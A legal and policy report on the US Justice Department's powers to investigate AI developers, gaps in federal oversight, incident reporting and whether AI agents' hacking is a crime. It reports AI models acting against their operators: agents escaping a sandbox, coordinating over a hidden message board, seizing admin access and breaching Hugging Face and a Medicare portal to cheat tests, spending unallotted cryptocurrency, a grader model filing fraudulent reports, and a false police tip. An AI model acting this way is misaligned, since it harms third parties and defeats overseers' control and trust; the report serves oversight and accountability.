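# The US Department of Justice and AI developers: its legal powers and the gaps in federal oversight

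## What the Justice Department is and how it differs from a regulator

The United States Department of Justice is the federal government's prosecutor, its chief criminal investigator and its lawyer in court. It can investigate AI developers, the companies that train advanced general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. It can also charge them with crimes, sue them, or ask a court to block their mergers. It has no general power to tell a developer in advance how to build or test a model. As of December 2026, no other federal agency has that power either, and none licenses advanced models or inspects the companies that make them. Much of the federal government's power over AI developers therefore belongs to the department.

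### The department's parts

The Attorney General, currently Todd Blanche, heads the department. The president appoints the Attorney General with the Senate's consent and can dismiss the appointee at will. The Deputy Attorney General ranks second and supervises most of the criminal and national security work. The Associate Attorney General ranks third and supervises most of the civil work.

Specialized divisions in Washington handle particular bodies of law, and five of them matter to AI developers. The Antitrust Division acts against monopolies, cartels and mergers that would harm competition. The Civil Division defends the government in lawsuits and sues on its behalf, often to recover money. The Criminal Division prosecutes federal crimes, including computer crime, and advises prosecutors elsewhere on hard cases. The National Security Division handles espionage, terrorism and illegal exports.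 In 2023 the department joined the Commerce Department in a strike force to prevent hostile states from illegally acquiring advanced American technology, with operations in more than ten cities, according to the Department of Commerce's *Justice and Commerce Departments Announce Creation of Disruptive Technology Strike Force*. The newest of the five is the National Fraud Enforcement Division.

The 93 US attorneys, whose offices are separate from these divisions, bring most federal prosecutions. Each is the chief federal prosecutor for a geographic district, except for one who covers two. The Northern District of California includes San Francisco and Silicon Valley, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, so a case against a developer could well start there.

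The FBI is also part of the department. Its agents interview witnesses, search premises and trace computer intrusions. Prosecutors then decide whether the evidence supports a charge.

### Criminal and civil liability

Criminal liability means being guilty of something Congress has made a crime. Prosecutors must prove every element of the crime beyond a reasonable doubt, to a unanimous jury if a jury hears the case, and a person who is convicted can go to prison. A company can also be convicted, but its punishment is a fine, payments to victims or court-supervised probation. Civil liability means having to pay money or change one's conduct without a criminal conviction. In a civil case, the government usually has to show only that its account is more likely true than not. The same conduct can lead to both kinds of liability. For example, a company that lies to a federal agency to win a contract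 may be prosecuted and also sued for the money.

Most serious federal crimes require criminal intent (*mens rea*), a state of mind such as purpose, knowledge or recklessness, which means seeing a serious risk and taking it anyway. Someone who orders an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks by itself) to break into a rival's servers acts with purpose. But if the agent breaks in during a badly designed test, the person using it may have had none of these states of mind, and carelessness alone is seldom a federal crime.

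An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something, and a company that disobeys one risks punishment for contempt of court. Injunctions are usually the closest the department comes to prevention. Under the federal fraud-injunction statute, for instance, the Attorney General can sue to stop a person who is "about to" commit wire fraud. The government must still point to a law that the conduct breaks or would break, so showing that a product is dangerous is not enough by itself.

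Prosecutors can use compulsory process, meaning demands for evidence that a company must obey. A subpoena orders the company to hand over documents or send a witness, and a search warrant lets agents enter and take evidence after a judge finds probable cause. Prosecutors often need very little justification to start issuing subpoenas, but these tools do not provide routine supervision because they give prosecutors no standing right to regular reports from a company or scheduled visits to its laboratories.

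### Enforcement and regulation

Enforcement means acting against a suspected violation of existing law, usually after the conduct has taken place. Regulation means setting binding rules for an industry and supervising it, often before harm occurs.

A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The company has to go to the FDA before it first tests the drug on people. It then runs further trials and submits the results, and the agency's reviewers judge whether the drug is safe and works. FDA inspectors can visit the factory.

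An AI developer decides how to test its model and when to release it. It may let the Commerce Department examine the model, and Curi (2026) reported in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that Commerce had already reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But those reviews are voluntary, and a developer can release a model without a favorable one.

The FDA can block a bad drug before anyone buys it, while a prosecutor normally acts after someone has lied, stolen or broken in. This difference in timing has exceptions. Companies must notify the government of large mergers before completing them, and regulators also punish past violations.

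Congress typically gives a regulator a broad statute, and the regulator fills it in with detailed rules that it can revise as the industry changes. The Justice Department mostly applies statutes as Congress wrote them, though it does write a few rules for business, such as its 2025 restrictions on transfers of Americans' bulk personal data to China and several other countries. The laws prosecutors can use against an AI developer are therefore mostly statutes written for other purposes, covering fraud, hacking, monopoly and exports. If a model creates a hazard that none of them covers, prosecutors have nothing to enforce until Congress acts.

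The burden of proof probably matters more than either. A drug maker has to show that its product is safe and effective before selling it, while an AI model stays on the market unless the government shows that its developer broke a law. Evidence about AI models will often be weak because even their makers cannot fully predict what they will do, so whether a model stays on the market will often depend on which side has the burden of proof.

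The Justice Department also differs from a regulator in who decides the outcome. FDA officials rule on a drug application themselves, and a disappointed company can ask a court to review the ruling. Prosecutors decide only whether to bring a case, and a judge or jury decides how it ends. Courts very rarely order a prosecutor to file charges, so a decision not to bring a case gets almost no outside review. When the department brings no case against an AI developer, nobody can infer that officials found its models sound, because they may never have examined them.

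Regulation can also make prosecution easier. If a company ships a drug without FDA approval, the department can prosecute it. The basic offense is a misdemeanor that requires no proof of intent, so prosecutors need only show that the company shipped the drug without approval. Federal law sets no comparable requirement for releasing an AI model, and the department does not propose to create one. In guidance for companies on 3 December 2026, it disclaimed any role as a "general regulator" of AI, according to *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026).

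The administration defends this arrangement. Scott Kupor, who directs the federal personnel office and helps lead the White House's AI task force, told Curi that the worst course would be to build a regulatory scheme on "a static set of knowledge" and then live with its unintended consequences. He and other officials also think outside audits and direct reports to corporate boards have consequences under securities law that rival traditional government oversight.

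Kupor's first argument is good against writing technical detail into a statute, but weaker against an agency that can amend its own rules. Congress creates such agencies largely because they can do this. The argument from securities law depends on the auditors finding the problem. Securities law also protects investors first, and the people a model harms may own no shares.

Three other federal bodies have a role in AI policy. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including those of AI companies, and shares antitrust enforcement with the Antitrust Division. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which advanced chips and related technologies need an export license. That is a regulator's power, but it regulates trade, not how models behave. Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under agreements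 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google Microsoft and xAI*.

### The White House's Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI), according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). In official use, the new term covers all AI, including basic systems. Within weeks, the White House had a Super Intelligence Force and the Justice Department had a separate Super Intelligence Task Force.

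Trump announced the White House body on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and the other members include Kupor, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also belong to it, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). None of the four officials Trump named to lead it holds a Justice Department post.

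The Force adopted its charter on 15 October. That gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). At the same meeting, the members agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications (those with both civilian and military or harmful uses), and "model control and accountability". They did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account that *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) cited from Bloomberg. Kupor has suggested that the Force may recommend dividing AI regulation among several agencies, though he told Curi that it was too early to know.

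In the meantime Michael is to build a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model past its safeguards. Stan said the Force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. That week the Force's leaders said they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" from AI companies. But Congress has not given the Force the power to fine or sue anyone. If a developer ignored the warning, any legal consequences would have to come from an agency that has those powers, and the Justice Department is the obvious candidate.

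### The department's Super Intelligence Task Force

Blanche described the department's own group, the SI Task Force, in an internal memo dated 13 October 2026, and the department announced it publicly on 5 November. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss, an associate deputy attorney general, lead it. Woodward's office oversees civil work, and Weiss's title places him on the Deputy Attorney General's side, which handles most criminal work. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes the group's job as coordinating civil and criminal enforcement involving AI, so the pairing suits it.

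*US Justice Department sets up AI task force* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on reporting by Nextgov, describes the duties the memo gives the SI Task Force. The task force's members will set priorities and write the department's internal rules for prosecuting AI crimes. They will also serve as the department's main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force and take over the AI Litigation Task Force, which Pam Bondi, then Attorney General, set up in January to challenge state AI laws in federal court.

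Having taken over that unit, the SI Task Force is now responsible both for prosecuting crimes that involve AI and for fighting states that try to regulate AI companies. In the founding memo of 9 January, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), Bondi quoted the president's view that these companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". The two jobs are compatible in principle, since a government can want fewer rules and still punish fraud. But the group investigating a developer may also be in court challenging a state law that the developer dislikes.

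The department's listed targets are mainly those who misuse AI. *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), a rewrite of the department's news release by the local outlet J News Network, lists foreign states and the groups they sponsor, transnational criminal organizations, and individuals or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. Blanche likewise spoke of prosecuting "individuals whose use of SI violates the law". An AI developer could be a target if it engaged in unlawful conduct, as any company could, but the list does not single out developers.

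Weiss said the Justice Department had a responsibility to use its law enforcement tools to "harden regular reporting on SI risk and response" and to ensure that companies keep "vigorous internal controls" so that the technology behaves as intended. These are a supervisor's aims, but no statute gives the department a supervisor's powers over AI developers. Prosecutors do have influence over companies that fear being charged, and the Department of Justice (2026) used it on 3 December, when it issued guidance on how prosecutors will judge the compliance programs of companies that develop or use AI.

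The SI Task Force also does not add to the department's legal powers. By law, nearly all of the department's functions belong to the Attorney General, who can delegate them, reassign lawyers and set priorities by memo. An Attorney General cannot use these powers to create a new crime or a new duty for AI companies.

As Stanciuc noted, the department did not say at the launch how many people would work for the SI Task Force or what it would cost. Without those figures, an outsider cannot tell whether the task force has its own investigators and trial lawyers or is mostly a committee of officials with other jobs.

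## How the department obtains information from an AI company

Most of the evidence about how an AI model behaves is on its developer's computers. The department can obtain it through four main kinds of legal demand: grand jury subpoenas, search warrants, civil investigative demands and national security process. Prosecutors can learn a great deal from these once they know what to look for, but they mostly depend on somebody else to first alert them to a problem.

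### Grand jury subpoenas

A grand jury is a group of 16 to 23 citizens who hear a prosecutor's evidence in private and decide whether to bring charges. In practice the prosecutor decides what to demand in the grand jury's subpoenas, and no judge has to approve them first.

Prosecutors can use a grand jury subpoena to obtain a company's records without probable cause. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court observed that a grand jury can investigate on mere suspicion that the law is being violated, "or even just because it wants assurance that it is not." A company can ask a judge to quash a subpoena as unreasonable or oppressive, but it will seldom win by arguing that the records are irrelevant. Since *United States v. R. Enterprises* (1991), it has had to show that there is no reasonable possibility that the records are relevant to the general subject of the investigation.

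A company can use attorney-client privilege to withhold confidential communications with its lawyers, but not the underlying facts. Companies have no Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination, so a developer cannot withhold a document because it is incriminating. Its employees have that right when they testify, but prosecutors can overcome it with a court order granting immunity, which prevents prosecutors from using the testimony against the witness. A company that loses in court and still refuses to comply can be fined for contempt.

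### Grand jury secrecy

Federal rules bar grand jurors, prosecutors and court staff from disclosing what happens before a grand jury. Witnesses may talk, so a developer could announce that it had received a subpoena. If prosecutors bring charges, much of the evidence becomes public at trial. Otherwise, the public normally learns nothing of what they found, even if the records showed a serious hazard that was not illegal.

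Other agencies are often in the same position. Prosecutors can share grand jury material with officials who help them enforce federal criminal law. For most other purposes, prosecutors need a court order, which a judge can usually grant only if the material will be used in connection with a court case. An agency that wanted the material to improve its tests of AI models would not qualify. The main exception is for national security. If a foreign state stole a model, prosecutors could pass what they learned about the theft to intelligence and defense officials.

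Grand jury secrecy also applies within the department. In *United States v. Sells Engineering* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the department's civil lawyers need a court order to see grand jury material. This complicates the SI Task Force's work, because its civil lawyers cannot read the grand jury material its prosecutors have collected unless a court allows it.

The company's records do not become secret just because a grand jury has copies. Another agency can demand the same records from the company if it has the legal power and knows they exist.

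### Search warrants

To get a search warrant, an agent gives a judge a sworn statement of the evidence. The judge must find probable cause, meaning a fair probability that evidence of a crime is in a particular place, and the warrant must describe what the agents may take. The company that holds the evidence does not have to be a suspect. For example, agents investigating a user can use a warrant to get that user's chats from an AI developer.

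A company usually learns of a search when the agents arrive. The main advantage of a warrant is that this leaves the company no time to destroy anything, but it also means the company can't contest the search beforehand. Afterwards it can ask a judge to order the return of its property or, if prosecutors charge it, to exclude the evidence from trial. Agents may copy whole storage devices and sort through them later. Grand jury secrecy does not automatically cover what agents seize, so they can share it more freely than evidence obtained by a grand jury. Judges often seal the agent's sworn statement at first, but many eventually become public.

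### Civil investigative demands

A civil investigative demand is an order to hand over documents, answer written questions or testify before the government has filed a lawsuit. The department has two main versions. The Attorney General or the head of the Antitrust Division can issue one for a civil antitrust investigation. The Attorney General or a delegate, such as a US attorney, can issue the other under the False Claims Act, which penalizes false claims for federal money. For either version, the official needs only reason to believe that the recipient may have relevant information. The recipient need not be a suspect, and no judge has to approve the demand.

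A company normally has up to 20 days to ask a federal court to narrow the demand or set it aside. If it refuses to comply, the department has to ask a court to enforce the demand.

Material obtained through a civil demand is exempt from public records requests, but officials can share it more widely than grand jury evidence. Antitrust lawyers can give it to the FTC for its own investigations. In a false-claims case, officials can share it with other agencies and with the whistleblower who brought the case. Criminal prosecutors can also use what civil lawyers collect if the civil investigation is genuine. A task force that wants its civil and criminal lawyers to see the same records therefore has a reason to start with a civil demand.

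The department can use these demands only in matters involving antitrust or claims for federal money. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's website during a test, the department probably could not use either kind, because the break-in would raise no antitrust question and would be unlikely to involve a claim for federal money.

### National security process

The FBI can issue a national security letter without a judge's approval if a senior FBI official certifies that the information is relevant to an investigation of international terrorism or foreign spying. The letter can require a communications provider to identify a customer and hand over billing records, but not the content of messages. A developer with a chat service may count as such a provider, though Congress wrote the law in 1986 with telephone companies in mind. The FBI can forbid the recipient to disclose the letter, and the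 recipient can challenge both the letter and the gag order in court.

For more intrusive searches and wiretaps, the department applies to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret. The Attorney General or another top official must approve the application, and a judge must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The target normally finds out only if the government uses the results in a prosecution. Intelligence agencies may receive the results, subject to rules that protect information about Americans.

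These powers suit cases where a foreign government has placed a spy inside an AI company, but they are of little use for finding out whether the company's own model is safe.

### What an overseer would want

Someone overseeing AI developers would probably start with the results of the companies' internal tests. Prosecutors can easily get these, since any subpoena or civil demand on a related subject would cover them, but they cannot get results from tests that the company never ran.

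The department can also obtain incident logs if the company has kept them. Once a company foresees a federal investigation, destroying records to obstruct it is a serious crime. Before that point, no general federal law requires a developer to keep logs of what its agents do. If a company has its lawyers investigate an incident, their analysis would probably be privileged, but the logs would not be.

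The department's ability to obtain model weights is more doubtful. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model with suitable software and hardware. Agents could seize them under a warrant if they had probable cause to think the weights were evidence of a crime. A subpoena can cover data, and the False Claims Act's definition of documents includes computer data along with "instructions and all other materials necessary to use or interpret" it. That wording arguably covers both the weights and the code needed to run them. But a developer would fight hard to protect its most valuable trade secret, and a judge might ask why test results would not be enough. Holding the weights would also make the department a target for thieves.

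The department would find it hardest to make a company run new tests, because a subpoena compels a company only to produce what it already has. In 2016 the department obtained an order for Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a terrorist's iPhone. Apple refused, the FBI found another way in, and the department dropped the matter before a higher court could rule. Courts have therefore not settled how much engineering work they can demand of a technology company. Once the government has filed a civil lawsuit, it can ask to "inspect, copy, test, or sample" the other side's electronic information. That could include a model, but only if the model mattered to the case.

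Staff testimony is easier to obtain. A grand jury can summon an engineer, who must testify without a lawyer in the room, while a witness under a civil demand may bring one. A confidentiality agreement with the company does not excuse a witness from answering. FBI agents can also ask staff for a voluntary interview, where lying about something important is a crime.

### No standing duty to report

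Each of these tools requires a suspected violation or a type of inquiry defined by law. Under *Morton Salt*, a grand jury can investigate just to get "assurance" that the law is not being violated, but its subject must still be crime. It cannot investigate whether a lawful model is safe enough. Each demand also applies only once, so a developer that hands over its incident logs in March normally has no duty to tell prosecutors about a new incident in April.

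The department can urge AI companies to be open in ways it cannot require. In the news release for its December guidance, it quoted Weiss urging companies to monitor their systems in real time and "welcome independent testing", although companies break no law by refusing such testing.

### How incidents come to light

The AI incidents of 2026 show how much disclosure depends on the developer. On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary plan for disclosing cases in which its models behave in unintended ways, along with six reports. A month later, the company's disclosure page listed 19 incidents, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most had happened in May or June, but OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later.

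In one incident, an agent got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model spent cryptocurrency from a wallet that its testers had not given it. In a third, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. The first two might interest a prosecutor, while the third looks more like a problem for a safety inspector. An inspector would want to know about all of them.

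Forlini also reported that OpenAI did not learn of three of the four latest incidents, all from June, until August or September. Until then, it could not have told a grand jury about them, even if it had answered every question truthfully.

The best-documented case is the breach of a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes it as the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Tom Williams's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) sets out a timeline based on emails and texts released in the Australian parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After trying and failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency,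 it broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company did not tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until 10 September. It emailed an address meant for security tips from the public, and staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. In it, OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

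Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that disclosure had taken "way too long", according to Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI apologized for both the unauthorized access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The company recorded the breach after about eight weeks and disclosed it another four weeks later. A reporting deadline could have shortened the four weeks before disclosure, but OpenAI would have needed better internal monitoring to record the breach sooner.

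Victims can also report crimes to the FBI if they know about them. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of "misaligned agent activity" by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Any of them in the United States could have reported a suspected crime. But in the Medicare case the victim learned of the intrusion from the company responsible, and other victims may also have been unaware until they were notified.

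Journalists are sometimes the first to report an incident. After a news report exposed one involving a wiki, OpenAI said it had considered the episode similar to cases of misalignment it had already shared. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company as adding that the AI field had no clear standard for reporting such behavior.

Anthropic's disclosures show a similar pattern. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the company itself told the government that its test model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. Another of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September, and the police heard about it in early October.

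### Federal reporting rules

Federal agencies have begun to describe what AI companies should report, without requiring them to report it. In October 2026 three agencies outside the Justice Department, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. *Key Practices* lists ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents, including "Notify Government". It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. As Hoefer explains, an event can count even if it affects nobody outside the company, and the agencies also want to hear about near-misses.

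Hoefer points out that a candid report could help a prosecutor as much as a safety researcher, because it may show what failed, what the engineers knew and when they knew it. A company that fears prosecution therefore has a reason to write less down. Keeping the reports from prosecutors would encourage candor, but it would also deprive the department of one of its best sources of information.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 directs CISA to require companies in critical infrastructure sectors to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. Agencies may use the reports to investigate the underlying crimes, but no one may use the reports themselves as evidence in court. Companies do not have to report until a final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, missed its October 2025 deadline for the final version and then set a target of May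 2026.

A final rule like the proposed one would still miss many AI incidents, because it would cover only harm to the reporting company's own systems. If an AI agent broke into an American hospital's network, the hospital might have to report the attack, but the agent's developer would not. A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule for listed companies has the same limitation.

Thallam (2026) argues in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* that Congress could create a reporting regime for failures in AI testing. Thallam blames the recent incidents on faulty test environments that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented. If that is right, reports would be useful even without a new theory of AI risk, because they would show which companies had neglected known precautions. A California law that took effect in January 2026 already requires large developers to report critical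 safety incidents, but the reports go to the state's emergency services office.

### Whistleblowers

An employee may know about an incident long before any victim does. Federal law makes it a crime to retaliate against someone for giving law enforcement officers truthful information about a federal offense. Other statutes protect particular groups, including employees of listed companies who report securities fraud, employees of federal contractors who report certain dangers related to their contracts, and people who report false claims.

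An engineer who reports a dangerous but lawful model may fall outside all of these protections. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because they focused on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. California's law does protect employees responsible for managing the gravest safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general or to federal authorities, which would include the FBI.

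Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law, a security flaw that could let someone steal AI technology, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety. They could report these to the Attorney General, among others. Someone punished for reporting could complain to the Labor Department and, if it did not act in time, sue in federal court. The bill lapses if it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

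## When an AI system's conduct can be a crime by its developer

Even with a full record of what an AI model did, prosecutors need a crime to charge and a defendant who had the criminal intent it requires. They cannot charge the model. If a model breaks into somebody's computer, the possible defendants are its developer, the developer's staff and whoever was using the model.

In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) wrote that a human who knowingly broke into systems this way would be committing a crime, but that the question is more complex when an AI agent does it. On the facts known so far, OpenAI probably did not commit a federal crime, because nobody at the company appears to have intended the break-in.

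### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws in software. It ran the test without the filters that block dangerous hacking in its public products. The models ran in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never meant to release was mainly responsible for the incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, was also involved.

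No human told the models to leave the sandbox. They were looking for answers to the test and inferred that Hugging Face might have them.

OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs. In late May, one team noticed an agent going online against the rules and using an improvised message board, where agents left notes for one another. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents that were using the message board to move through the company's network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. They took the service offline and blocked the routes they knew about, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders handling the response did not yet know about the message board or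 understand its significance.

The agents were back online by 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also altered a private repository, but the change never reached Hugging Face's products. The research institute METR later found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

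Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its systems on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and told the company. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. A week later, it added that its models had also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on other services during the incident.

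### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is the main federal law against hacking. Four of its offenses might fit the Hugging Face case. The table lists the elements of each offense, as they appear in the U.S. Code, and the maximum prison term for a first offense.

| Offense | What the defendant must do | Required result | State of mind about the result | Longest term |
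|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Intentionally access a computer without authorization, or exceed authorized access | Obtaining information | None specified | 1 year, or 5 in aggravated cases |
| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly cause the transmission of a program, code or command | Damage without authorization | Intent | 10 years if the harm is serious enough, otherwise 1 |
| (a)(5)(B) | Intentionally access a computer without authorization | Damage | Recklessness | 5 years if the harm is serious enough, otherwise 1 |
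| (a)(5)(C) | Intentionally access a computer without authorization | Damage and loss | None specified | 1 year |

An (a)(2) offense is aggravated if the defendant acted for commercial gain or to further another crime or civil wrong, or if the information obtained was worth more than $5,000. The harm is serious enough for either of the two (a)(5) felonies if, for example, it costs victims at least $5,000 in a year or damages ten or more computers. Prison terms are longer if an (a)(5)(A) offense causes serious injury or death.

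The (a)(5) offenses and the relevant part of (a)(2) apply only to a "protected computer". In practice, that means any computer connected to the internet, according to the Congressional Research Service, so Hugging Face's servers qualify.

### Whether the access was authorized

The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a license plate in a police database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The Court held, by six votes to three, that his improper motive did not make the search a violation of the Act. According to SCOTUSblog's *Van Buren v. United States*, someone with permission to use a computer exceeds that permission only by obtaining information from areas that are off-limits to them, such as particular files or databases.

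In the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*, Orin Kerr, a scholar of computer crime, compared the test to a gate. A person violates the Act by getting past the gate when it is down. The Court did not decide whether a contract rule can count as a gate or whether the gate must be a technical barrier.

Prosecutors would not need to answer that question in this case, because Hugging Face protected its servers and private repositories with technical barriers, and the agents got past them using leaked credentials and previously unknown flaws. Finding a password that someone carelessly left on the internet does not give a stranger permission to use it. The agents also read some public web pages, which was probably lawful.

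### Who accessed the servers

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, decided *Amazon v. Perplexity* on 4 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. It was the first federal appeals court to consider how the Act applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

Perplexity makes a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the Amazon store and later won an injunction, but the appeals court lifted it. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the judges reasoned that only a person can access a computer under the Act and that the assistant is a tool. The user was the person who accessed Amazon's site, because the user's own browser communicated with Amazon and Perplexity's servers never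 did so directly.

OpenAI ran the test itself, so it has no user to blame. The agents worked from its systems, although they relayed some commands through other companies' services. If the agents were tools, OpenAI is the obvious candidate for the person using them, since the Act's definition of "person" includes corporations. But the Ninth Circuit stressed that its ruling was narrow and left open how to treat agents that contact a server directly. EFF, a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case, quotes the judges as finding "little to no existing caselaw" on who is responsible for what AI agents do.

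### Whether the access was intentional

Three of the four offenses require intentional access, and a case against OpenAI would probably fail on that requirement. If the models were OpenAI's tools, the company may have accessed Hugging Face's servers through them, but that doesn't show it meant to. The Senate committee that worked on the 1986 Act explained that an intentional act must be the person's "conscious objective". OpenAI's objective was to measure hacking inside a sandbox, and it had tried to keep the models off the internet, though not well enough. The agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios, which the company is very unlikely to have wanted.

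The Justice Department's own policy on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, last updated in May 2022, also bars prosecutors from charging unauthorized access unless the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. No evidence has emerged that anyone at OpenAI knew its agents were inside Hugging Face before 20 July, a week after the break-in ended. The policy also tells prosecutors to decline cases of good-faith security research, but that would be a weaker defense for OpenAI. It covers people who access a computer solely to test or fix its security, and the agents entered Hugging Face's servers to cheat on a test.

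Some lawyers think recklessness could be enough. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), published in August, points to (a)(5)(B), the offense of recklessly causing damage. It argues that OpenAI told a highly capable model to exploit software flaws, deliberately disabled the model's safeguards and left it with a limited connection to the outside world. A prosecutor could call that reckless disregard of a known risk.

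Recklessness in (a)(5)(B) applies to the damage, and the defendant must still have accessed the computer intentionally. Running a dangerous test in a weak sandbox may show recklessness about whether the models would get into someone else's computer, but the Act does not make recklessness about access a crime.

The two cases that Cohen and colleagues cite do not solve this problem. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a graduate student who had released a self-copying program that crashed computers across the early internet. The court held that prosecutors did not have to prove that Morris intended the damage, but he had written the program to enter other people's computers, so his access was intentional. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a civil case, the carmaker had deliberately sent customers' cars a software update that allegedly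 damaged them, whereas OpenAI did not send its models to Hugging Face.

### Whether there was damage

The Act defines damage as impairment to the "integrity or availability" of data, a program, a system or information. Copying a file leaves the original intact, so downloading the repositories may not count as damage. Prosecutors would have a better argument that the altered repository and the code the agents ran on Hugging Face's servers count. Loss would be easier to prove because it includes the reasonable cost of responding to an intrusion. Replacing stolen credentials and investigating dozens of servers must have cost far more than $5,000.

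Nothing suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted to damage Hugging Face, which rules out (a)(5)(A). Recklessness is more plausible. OpenAI knew by 5 July that agents had taken over one of its internal services, and it restarted the hacking tests two days later. It would reply that it had blocked the known routes first. A jury could reasonably decide either way, but it would consider recklessness only if prosecutors had proved intentional access.

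### How a company acquires criminal intent

A company has no mind, so courts rely on its employees' state of mind to decide whether it is guilty. Since a 1909 Supreme Court case about a railroad, a company has been criminally liable for a crime an employee commits on the job, at least partly for the company's benefit. The employee need not be senior, and the company can be liable even if it had forbidden the conduct. If an OpenAI engineer deliberately used a model to steal a rival's data for the company, both the engineer and OpenAI could be guilty.

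For many federal crimes, it is enough that the defendant acted knowingly. The defendant had to know the facts that made the conduct criminal, but did not have to know that it was illegal, as the online law journal Just Security explains. In a large company, this knowledge may be scattered among many people, and prosecutors have two ways to deal with that.

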